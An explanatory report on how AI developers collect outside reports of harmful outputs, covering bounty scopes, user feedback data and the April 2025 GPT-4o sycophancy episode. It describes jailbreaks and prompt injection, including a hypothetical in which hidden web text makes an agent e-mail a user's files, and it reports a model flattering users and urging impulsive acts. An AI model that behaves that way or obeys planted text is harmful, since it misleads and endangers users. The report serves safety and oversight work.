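# Public reporting and bounty programmes for harmful outputs of AI models

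## What reporting and bounty programmes are

Reporting and bounty programmes let outsiders tell the developer of an AI model, or a public body, that the model has produced something harmful or false. Some are simply a button under each of a chatbot's answers. Others offer money for valid findings, or give a large group of volunteers a task for a few days. Developers, regulators and independent groups all run them. The idea comes from software security, where companies paid outsiders for bug reports long before chatbots existed. It is hard to apply to AI largely because a language model (the program behind a chatbot) may give a dangerous answer once and a sound one the next time.

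A medical case published in August 2025 illustrates most of the problems these programmes face. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and read that bromide can replace chloride. For three months he ate sodium bromide instead of table salt. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reports that he then arrived at an emergency department with hallucinations, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation. They wrote, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post, that they would never know for certain what ChatGPT had told him, "since individual responses are unique and build from previous inputs". OpenAI's spokesperson, cited in Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*,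 pointed to the company's terms, which do not list diagnosis or treatment among the product's intended uses.

In October 2026 the newsletter writer Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four current chatbots, and none of them repeated the mistake. The result is encouraging for those chatbots, but it is weak evidence about the original answer because the models were newer and nobody has the original wording.

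Most users who come across a bad answer are in a milder version of the same position. Suppose a user asks about a diet, gets advice that looks dangerous, then asks the same question again and gets sensible advice. She has to decide whether to tell the company, a health regulator or a public database, and what to show them. A screenshot of the bad answer is some evidence, but the company can repeat her question, get the sensible answer and close the report. In a similar dispute, The Guardian reported that Google's AI summaries gave wrong health information and that the same search could produce different summaries at different times. Google disputed both the examples and the conclusions, according to Search Engine Journal.

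### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then uses the text so far, including the new token, to compute the next step, so an early draw can change the whole answer. For example, after "You could replace it with", one token leads to potassium chloride and another to bromide.

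A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, yet the same prompt can still produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change which token is picked when two are almost equally probable.

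A chatbot's answer can also depend on the wording of the prompt and the version of the model. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which two participants presented the same life-threatening condition to a chatbot. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot advised going to the emergency room. The other left the phrase out, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying home. OpenAI objected that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. This may well be right, and it also means that a report can go out of date before anyone reads it.

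In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often chance changes whether a model refuses a harmful request. He put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random draws), and had another AI model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature zero it still changed for 5 to 12%, though some of those changes were errors by the labelling model. Labels changed most often for requests for copyrighted text and very rarely for requests about self-harm, so the average overstates the instability on the most serious subjects. The models were also far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Even so, a single safe answer is weak evidence against a report,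 because a failure that occurs in 10% of tries has a 90% chance of not appearing in a single retry.

### Flaws, incidents and the other terms

The field's terms come from several professions, and people use them loosely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI reporting systems, offers useful definitions. A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has occurred. An *incident* is a real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Security professionals use *vulnerability* for conditions that may lead to an incident. In the bromide case, the man's poisoning was an incident if the chatbot's answer contributed to it. The flaw was the model's tendency to suggest bromide to someone asking about food, and it would have existed even if the man had never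 bought any.

Three further terms concern people who make a model fail on purpose.

- A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block.
- A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of prohibited requests, so whoever finds one has no need to start again for each forbidden subject.
- *Prompt injection* is text that someone plants in material a model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and that makes the model act against its user.

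In a jailbreak the user wants the forbidden output, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim and may never learn of the attack. This difference affects who can be expected to report each kind.

Harmful outputs and false outputs only partly overlap. Working instructions for a weapon may be entirely accurate, while an invented reference at the end of a correct answer is false but usually harms nobody. A study in *BMJ Open*, summarised in The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*, put health questions to five chatbots and rated about half the responses problematic, but fewer than 20% highly problematic. No chatbot produced a complete and accurate list of references for any question. A programme that accepted reports of every false statement would receive an enormous number, mostly about minor errors.

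The bromide answer is hard to classify. The doctors thought the swap ChatGPT described was probably for other purposes, such as cleaning. If so, the answer was true, but it caused harm because ChatGPT gave it to a man who was asking about his diet.

### The five channels

Outsiders send reports to developers and public bodies in five main ways. A report button is built into the product. A public form or database is separate from the product and accepts reports from anyone, often about any company's system. A beta test gives a limited group early access in return for comments. A bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. A contest gives many people the same task for a fixed period and ranks or rewards the results. These types are generalisations, and real programmes mix them.

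| Channel | Who takes part | What it is good at finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report button | Ordinary users, in the middle of a conversation | Failures in everyday use, while the exchange is still on the screen | Errors the user cannot recognise; harm that appears weeks later |
| Public form or database | Researchers, journalists, people affected by a system they may never have used | Incidents with real consequences; flaws that several companies' models share | Cases whose witnesses do not know the form exists; often the exact model version and the transcript |
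| Beta test | Invited or volunteer users before general release | Faults in new features, while changing them is still cheap | Rare failures; uses and languages absent from the group |
| Bounty | Security researchers and skilled amateurs, for money | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and other failures that take effort to provoke | Whatever the rules exclude; harm that arises when nobody is attacking |
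| Contest | A crowd working on one task for a limited time | Many comparable attempts at a single question | Everything outside the task; flaws that appear after the closing date |

None of the five would easily have caught the bromide answer. The man could have pressed a report button when he read it, but he had no reason to because he thought the advice was good. Three months later, his doctors knew the advice was bad but had no transcript to attach to a form.

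It is also uncertain whether a bounty programme would have accepted the report. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside the Security Bug Bounty it had run since April 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new programme covers prompt injection by third parties and data leaks, among other things, but excludes jailbreaks that yield only rude language or easily searchable information. OpenAI may, case by case, reward people who find flaws that enable direct harm to users and can propose a fix.

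OpenAI has a form for reporting content, and several public databases accept incidents involving any AI system. However, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that even many researchers who look for flaws did not know of the existing options. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance causes harm, users have no channel to report it and no record exists outside the platform. This is too strong if taken literally, but it is probably close to the practical situation for a patient or a hospital doctor.

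### From software bugs to bias and safety bounties

Software bug bounties grew out of conflict between vendors and the outside researchers who found security holes in their products, whom vendors treated as adversaries. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes how this antagonism gave way to an arrangement in which the finder received a reward and the vendor had time to repair the hole before the public heard of it. This gave finders a legal alternative to publishing the bug at once or selling it.

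In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) proposed extending bug bounties to AI. They argued that people with no tie to a developer had too little incentive, and no formal process, to look for bias and safety problems and report them. Companies already did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its flaws, but mostly with their own staff. Journalists and civil society groups had exposed several biased systems, and users with complaints went to social media or the press. Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties", which would pay users for bringing such complaints to the company. As evidence that payment works, they cited the many millions of dollars paid out through bug bounties, but this shows only that people will report software bugs for money.

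They acknowledged that some properties of a system are hard to discover even with a bounty, and that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance. They also warned that a badly specified bounty could draw talented people into useless work. Twitter tried the idea in July 2021 on an algorithm that cropped images, and *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) cites later efforts by organisations including the US Department of Defense and the non-profit Humane Intelligence.

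Much of the practice from software programmes carries over to AI models. Companies can scale rewards to severity and offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Finders can follow coordinated disclosure, telling the affected developers first and the public later, on an agreed timetable.

The comparison with software bugs is weaker when it comes to repair. A software bug usually has a location in the code. An engineer finds the faulty lines, changes them and reruns the input that caused the failure to check that it now works, though some bugs are intermittent and harder to check. A harmful output often has no such location. No line of code in ChatGPT recommends bromide. The chemical similarity between chloride and bromide is spread across the many numbers that the model learned in training, and chemistry students have good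 reason to ask about it. The developer can train the model further or add a filter that checks its answers. Either step may make the failure rarer without removing it, and a differently worded question may bring it back.

This does not hold for every AI flaw. If an assistant sends private files to a stranger because of a prompt injection, the developer can change ordinary code so that the assistant must ask the user before sending anything. The injection may still fool the model, but it does less damage.

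In 2020, Brundage and colleagues suggested that a developer might pay for a finding even when no fix is ready, because an accurate description of a weakness is useful to the people who rely on the system. This differs a little from the usual practice in software, where the finder keeps quiet while the vendor prepares a patch.

AI systems from different companies can also share flaws. Longpre and Appel note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, and that researchers who report flaws at all may tell only one developer. Similarly, a bug in a shared software component affects every product that contains it, but the component has a name and its users can look it up. When two chatbots from different companies fail in the same way, it is often unclear who else needs to know.

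### Why ask outsiders, and what their reports cannot show

The main argument for outside reports is that users see far more of a model's answers than a laboratory can test. According to KIOS, OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information. If each asked one question and one answer in 100,000 were dangerous, there would be 400 dangerous answers a day, but a laboratory that tested 10,000 such questions would have only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. The rate is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare failure in a heavily used product.

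Outsiders also know things that a testing team does not. In the Guardian's investigation, the chief executive of a cancer charity saw at once that a summary wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. A developer could hire specialists in gynaecological cancer and eating disorders, but could hardly hire one for every subject and language in which people ask questions. Longpre and colleagues add that developers cannot foresee every setting in which others will deploy their models, and that outside researchers bring independence and new methods.

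These channels capture only failures that someone notices, knows where to report and thinks worth reporting, so the reports are not a random sample. Noticing is the hardest part for ordinary users. In the *Nature Medicine* study, participants who had consulted a chatbot identified the condition described to them only about a third of the time, and people who cannot tell what is wrong with a patient will rarely spot a bad answer about it. Bounties skew the sample further towards the failures they pay for. A hundred reports about one subject may mean that a failure is common or that a newspaper covered the subject the day before.

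A well-documented report can establish that a flaw exists, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how often it occurs, and a lack of reports is weak evidence that a system is safe. Some harms will rarely appear in individual reports. Brundage and colleagues cite the work of Ziad Obermeyer and others, who uncovered racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients. Finding it took substantial analysis of many patients' records, whereas each patient could see at most their own result.

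## Deciding which failures to accept

The organiser of a reporting programme first has to decide its *scope*, the list of products and failures on which it accepts reports. The scope largely determines what the organiser can learn. Suppose a company pays only for jailbreaks that extract instructions for biological weapons. After a year, it will have fairly good evidence about the strength of its safeguard against them, but almost none about whether its chatbot gives dangerous diet advice, because nobody had a reason to report that.

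A company that excludes a type of failure from its bounty programme may still want to hear about it. It usually directs people to a form or a report button, and doesn't pay for these reports.

### What three companies accept

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run standing programmes, but their scopes differ. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, announced in March (OpenAI, 2026), mainly covers *agents*, products that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing the web or sending e-mail. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is limited to universal jailbreaks. Google opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes its scope.

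| Programme | Accepts | Excludes | Where excluded reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (rules of March 2026) | Prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent or leaks the user's data; other harmful actions by agents; leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information; ways around account bans and anti-automation controls | Jailbreaks; breaches of content policy without demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Unauthorised access to data or features: the Security Bug Bounty. Some jailbreaks: occasional private campaigns |
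| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (rules of March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions | Narrow jailbreaks; other subjects; technical flaws in Anthropic's computer systems | Technical flaws: the Responsible Disclosure Policy. Harmful or false answers: no destination named |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program (as launched in October 2025) | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, steal a model's parameters or persistently disable a service | Jailbreaks and other problems with the content of answers | Feedback tools inside each product |

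Anthropic's scope is even narrower than the table suggests. A jailbreak has to get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Participants apply to join, and Anthropic gives those it accepts the questions it will use to judge their jailbreaks. The company has since added a bounty for jailbreaks that unlock a model's ability to attack software, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal.

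OpenAI's list is longer but comes with conditions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, an attacker must be able to use the flaw to cause material harm, and there must be a clear set of steps that can address it. OpenAI also requires prompt injections to work at least half the time. The company raised the rewards in its separate security programme in November 2026, but Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) mentions no change to the scope of the safety programme.

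Google judges a prompt injection by its result, so two accounts of its programme that seem to disagree are probably both right. SecurityWeek lists prompt injection among the exclusions, while Génération-NT's *IA : un bug bounty de Google avec jusqu'à 30 000 $* gives an injection that unlocks someone's front door through a Google Home device as an example of what Google will pay for. Planted text that opens a door is a security flaw, whereas making a chatbot write something odd is a content problem. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* drew much the same line, accepting injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account, but excluding jailbreaks and false answers in the user's own session.

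The scopes of OpenAI's and Google's programmes overlap a good deal, but Anthropic's hardly overlaps with either. Comparing how many valid reports each company received is therefore almost useless for judging whose models are safer.

### How other vendors treat AI flaws

These three companies are unusual in having AI-specific programmes. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for reporting policies at 264 companies that sell AI products, taken from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner. They searched company websites, bounty platforms and search engines, and found 168 documents, ranging from full bounty rules to a bare contact address. Forty-eight of the companies mentioned AI flaws, and the researchers sorted what those policies said into themes. To check the sorting, two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed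 well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 companies (36%). About 40% of the companies ran a paid bounty. The researchers classed 46 companies as explaining how to report AI flaws and 115 as having policies that did not address them. The remaining seven companies refused AI reports outright.

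Where policies did name particular AI flaws, acceptance depended heavily on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Eight vendors excluded such failures because they saw too little demonstrable impact, and seven because they regarded the behaviour as expected. Five objected that the failures are not reproducible, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two wrote that they could not patch them.

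Across 264 companies, the researchers found only 11 mentions of jailbreaking and seven of hallucination, so the study is better evidence that vendors rarely address these failures than of whether they would accept reports of them. A policy that omits AI does not always mean the vendor will refuse a report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not mention AI. The paper also appears to contain some errors. It gives two different acceptance rates for hallucinations, so its counts are safer to rely on than its percentages. It also attributes to Microsoft a definition that appears almost word for word in Google's older rules.

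Piao and colleagues place Microsoft and Meta among the nine vendors that do most to encourage AI reports. Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems. The study also lists Meta among the vendors that reject failures nobody can reproduce consistently. OpenAI was then in a different group, which sent AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. The study is out of date on OpenAI and Google because it ended in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its safety bounty and Google opened its AI programme.

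### Why vendors exclude bad answers

OpenAI argued in the original rules of its security bounty, quoted by TechTarget, that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". By July 2024 the rules on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the bounty, excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations unless they had a verifiable effect on security. OpenAI also does not assign either of them numbers for the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Google argues, according to Génération-NT, that content problems need long-term work across several disciplines, which a one-off reward does not suit.

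One argument against paying for individual bad answers is that anyone can produce one by typing, and a model can give an unlimited number of them. Staff also often cannot tell whether an answer is harmful without knowing who asked and why. An explanation of how a poison works is dangerous to give to some people and routine for a toxicology student. Retraining or filtering may not remove the failure, so the company can pay for one bad answer and soon receive a claim for a slightly different one.

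Experience in software security gives some support to the worry about the number of reports. Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority were invalid. Google's *Expanding Transparency* adds that the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Bad chatbot answers are even easier to produce than plausible bug reports, so a bounty for them might well do worse. A narrow scope reduces the number of valid reports but does little to stop invalid ones, which Google received in large numbers even though its open-source bounty had a technical scope.

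The argument about repair is only partly right. Developers also cannot reliably train a model to ignore instructions planted in the text it reads, but OpenAI and Google still pay for reports of these prompt injections. Ordinary code can limit the damage that prompt injections cause, and a better filter can limit the damage from some dangerous content.

Companies pay for reports of content failures when they have a particular safeguard to test. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), applicants competed to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety. The fixed list gave OpenAI a way to judge success, which an open invitation to report "harmful content" would not provide.

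Another reason Google gives for rejecting jailbreaks, quoted by Piao and colleagues, is that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session". This is persuasive if the result is a rude poem, but much less so if the user wants help with a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session.

### What the critics want covered

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the scopes of all three companies are too narrow. It proposes that every developer pay for reports of a model giving substantial help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. More broadly, it proposes accepting almost any failure that could cause substantial harm and was not simply the user's mistake.

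The incident record gives this some support. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. However, the database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to write about an offensive chatbot than about a data leak that the company quietly fixed. The researchers recommend that vendors at least track these problems through dedicated reporting channels and monitoring, but they do not go as far as recommending that bounties cover content.

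Some paid channels exist for reporting dangerous content. Anthropic pays for biological jailbreaks, and OpenAI has run private campaigns on the same subject. These programmes admit people by application, so a nurse who comes across a dangerous answer by accident is unlikely to be a participant. The essay notes that both companies also require a non-disclosure agreement. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, though the essay found no promise of payment for them.

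For dangerous medical advice or encouragement of self-harm, the critics are close to right. The main way to earn a reward for reporting such failures at the three companies is OpenAI's clause allowing case-by-case rewards for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. When the essay appeared, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six findings. The essay's preferred explanation for so few rewards is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but it also suggests that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets the rules strictly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted and rejected.

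Google plans to automatically publish highly rewarded reports to its main bounty programme that arrive from December 2026 onwards. Researchers will see which reports Google valued, but not the rejected ones, which would settle most arguments about scope.

The vendors have a good case for excluding ordinary bad answers but a weak one for excluding severe ones. A company could widen its programme's scope one subject at a time, with a published list of serious harms and a test for each, much as the biological bounties already do.

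### False statements

Hallucinations are harder to fit into a bounty than jailbreaks. They are common, and checking them can require a pharmacist for one report and a tax lawyer for the next. Most do little damage. Piao and colleagues quote Amazon's policy, which describes such issues as having "no clear application security impact". Even the Effective Altruism Forum essay recommends not paying for hallucinations until they are so rare that a company's own tests no longer find new ones.

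Another difficulty is that bounty rules are written for flaws that an attacker could exploit. OpenAI asks how someone could abuse a flaw, and Google, in its older rules, asked for an attack scenario or a feasible path to harm. But a chatbot that gives a wrong dose to a parent who asked an honest question can harm someone without an attacker being involved. A report of that answer could be accurate, serious and easy to reproduce, and still not qualify under such rules.

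A workable rule for false statements might require reporters to give a claim that staff can check, the harm it could cause and a failure rate. Suppose a chatbot tells an adult that eight grams of paracetamol a day is safe. The reporter would quote the sentence, cite the usual maximum of four grams, explain that an overdose can destroy the liver, and note that the answer appeared in 6 of 40 new conversations that began with the same question. Staff without medical training could check most of this in a few minutes.

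Such a rule could give the wrong result in the bromide case, because the answer may have been true for other uses. A reviewer would have to judge the claim as an answer to the question, not as a sentence on its own.

The rule that reporters must state a harm also needs limits, because an inventive reporter can describe a harm from almost any error. A company could restrict the bounty to a short published list of subjects, such as medicine doses, emergency symptoms and criminal accusations against named people. It would also have to decide whether wrong doses for two painkillers count as one flaw or two. The cause inside the model is usually unknown, so it may be most practical to pay once per subject for each version of the model. The bounty would not cover invented references or wrong dates, but users could still report them through the button in the product. It is unknown how many reports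 would qualify under such a rule, so a company would be wise to try it on one subject first.

Companies with narrower products may have the closest existing practice. Priceline, a travel company, includes misleading responses in its definition of harmful output. It reviews reports of AI problems case by case and pays for those that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way". A travel company can check many of its chatbot's claims, such as prices and refund terms, against its own records, but the developer of a general chatbot has no comparable records for everything its users ask about.

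### Five reports under two sets of rules

The following reports are invented. Assume that each one concerns a product of the company that receives it.

| Report | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent e-mail the user's private files to a stranger in 14 of 20 tries | Accept | Outside the scope |
| One jailbreak draws detailed answers to a whole set of dangerous biological questions | Outside the public programme; possibly eligible in a private campaign | Accept, if the reporter is a participant and the jailbreak is new |
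| A chatbot suggests bromide as a replacement for table salt in 3 of 20 conversations about diet | Probably reject, though the case-by-case clause leaves some room | Outside the scope |
| A chatbot states that a named teacher has a conviction for theft, and court records show none | Probably reject | Outside the scope |
| A fault in the website lets one customer read another's conversations | Transfer to the Security Bug Bounty | Send to the Responsible Disclosure Policy |

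The bromide report is the hardest to decide. The reporter could show a direct path to harm and propose a discrete remedy, such as a filter that stops the chatbot from recommending bromide in answers about food. But that filter would not stop it from recommending other poisonous substitutes. OpenAI would have to decide whether the report describes a bug or amounts to a request for "general product improvements", which the company does not reward, according to ITPro. Rejection is more likely because no attacker is involved. The report about the teacher has the same weakness, since blocking one name would leave the model just as likely to accuse someone else.

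No report in the table qualifies for both safety bounties. The biological jailbreak is the most awkward case, because OpenAI pays for such findings only during campaigns. Someone who found one between campaigns could report it immediately through an unpaid channel, or hold it until the next campaign and hope to be admitted, though the jailbreak might keep working in the meantime.

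## Collecting reports from users and beta testers

Most people who get a harmful answer from a chatbot weren't looking for one. They have never read bounty rules, and they won't ask the same question 40 times to estimate a failure rate. If they tell the developer anything, they will probably just press the thumbs-down button under the answer. Developers can collect these ratings cheaply and in huge numbers. But a rating records whether someone liked an answer, so it can miss harm when people like answers that are bad for them, as they sometimes do.

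### What happens to a thumbs-down

Meta's BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that the company opened to the public in August 2022, is unusually well documented. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside any message. After a thumbs-down, they could choose a reason (off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam-like or other) and type a comment. If they left no comment, Meta received only the message, the conversation around it and a one-word reason.

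Many current products offer something similar, but users may struggle to find or understand it. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) compared the feedback tools in 32 AI products and asked 24 experts at eBay, which collaborated on the study, to rate a dozen of them. The common problems were hard-to-find tools, unclear wording and little attention to what the user gets in return. The comparison mainly covers what appears on the screen, so it is poor evidence about who reads the feedback.

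Staff may often not read the conversations that users rate with a thumbs up or down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses of these ratings. The company compares them between a new model and the current one before a release, and it has used them in training. Neither use requires anyone to read the conversation. A user who wants a person to look at a particular answer is therefore better off using a reporting form, if the product has one.

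Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used ratings from BlenderBot's users to improve the chatbot. They first used 94,428 thumbs ratings to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts whether people would call a message good or bad. Its predictions matched the verdicts of paid crowdworkers for 80.7% of test messages. Dropping users whose ratings often disagreed with the predictions raised the figure to 82%, and adding the crowdworkers' own ratings to the training data raised it to 89.2%. The researchers then used the reward model to label BlenderBot's past messages and trained the chatbot to produce more good messages and fewer bad ones. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new version's messages good, compared with 85.3% for the old one.

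Ratings can clearly improve a chatbot. Dropping users who disagree with others too often is a sensible defence against dishonest ratings, but it can also remove reports of rare harms. For example, such a filter may drop a pharmacist who keeps flagging a dosing error that everyone else misses.

### How much BlenderBot's users flagged

Meta opened BlenderBot to the public because conversations with paid crowdworkers may not reflect what ordinary users care about (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). Only adults in the United States could take part, and they had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. Information Age reported that the chatbot was soon producing antisemitic stereotypes and claiming that Donald Trump was still president. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive answers "painful" to see but defended public demos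 as necessary, according to Fortune.

In the first few days, a quarter of participants gave feedback, and they flagged 0.11% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate. This sounds reassuring. Xu and colleagues later analysed about 15 weeks of data, covering 2.8 million messages from the chatbot, and had crowdworkers judge a sample independently, with three people for each message and the majority deciding. The crowdworkers found far more problems than the users had flagged:

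| Problem | Share of messages that users flagged | Share that crowdworkers judged to have the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Off-topic | 0.85% | 2.1% |
| Nonsensical | 1.04% | 6.0% |

The gap for inappropriate messages is even wider than it looks. Users flagged 2,272 messages as inappropriate, but the crowdworkers rated 45.8% of these as good, which leaves about 1,200 that they considered bad in some way. If 1.1% of all messages were inappropriate, there were about 30,000 of them, and users caught roughly 4%.

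This estimate is rough because the 1.1% rests on a small number of messages, some users may have chosen a different reason for the same problem, and a crowdworker reading someone else's conversation can miss what upset the person in it. Even so, the 4% would have to be very wrong for the true figure to be acceptable. The flags still helped find bad messages, since crowdworkers rated 82.5% of the messages without feedback as good.

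OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022 and also ran a "Feedback Contest". According to *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the contest encouraged users to report problematic outputs from their own conversations. Such a contest gives ordinary users a reason to explain what is wrong with an output instead of only clicking thumbs-down, though it probably attracts people who enjoy looking for faults.

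### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of user ratings is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The model had become *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

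The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in reinforcement learning, which score a model's answers so that training can make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

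Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test that measured sycophancy. It gave the good results from real users more weight than the vague unease of a few experts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

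The good numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had used thumbs ratings partly to train the model and partly to judge it. A model that had learned to get approving ratings would be expected to do well on such a test whether or not its answers had improved. The experts' impressions were vague, but they were independent of the training.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern at Anthropic. They used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, looking for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Severe potential for these harms was rare. The most common type, distorting beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers also examined conversations on which users had given feedback.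 Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the baseline. The study measures only potential harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next, and some people may simply want to defer to a chatbot. But the results suggest that the problem behind the GPT-4o episode isn't limited to one company.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, hallucination and personality, as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even small updates along with their known limitations, and sometimes run an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before release and comment on it directly.

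These changes address the mistake OpenAI made, but the company didn't say how much unease is enough to block a release. Expert testers will dislike something about almost every new model, so blocking a release over any bad feeling would be unworkable. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it discovered the problem that weekend. The company hasn't said which signal mattered most, so the episode doesn't show that user feedback is useless.

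### Planning a beta test

The most important choice in using a beta test or public preview to find harmful outputs is who takes part. A company looking for dangerous medical answers needs some pharmacists and nurses among its testers, as well as ordinary patients, who word their questions differently. Volunteers for an alpha phase are likely to be enthusiasts, who may be slow to notice that a chatbot has become too agreeable. Inviting some users at random would help.

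The questions testers are asked matter almost as much. Asking "Did you like this answer?" would have given OpenAI more of the evidence that misled it. A question such as "Did the assistant agree with something you know to be wrong?" addresses the failure much more directly. Examples of past failures help testers get started but tend to lead them all to look for similar ones. In the study by Deng and colleagues, people who viewed more examples filed more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), but those who viewed many often submitted close variations on those examples.

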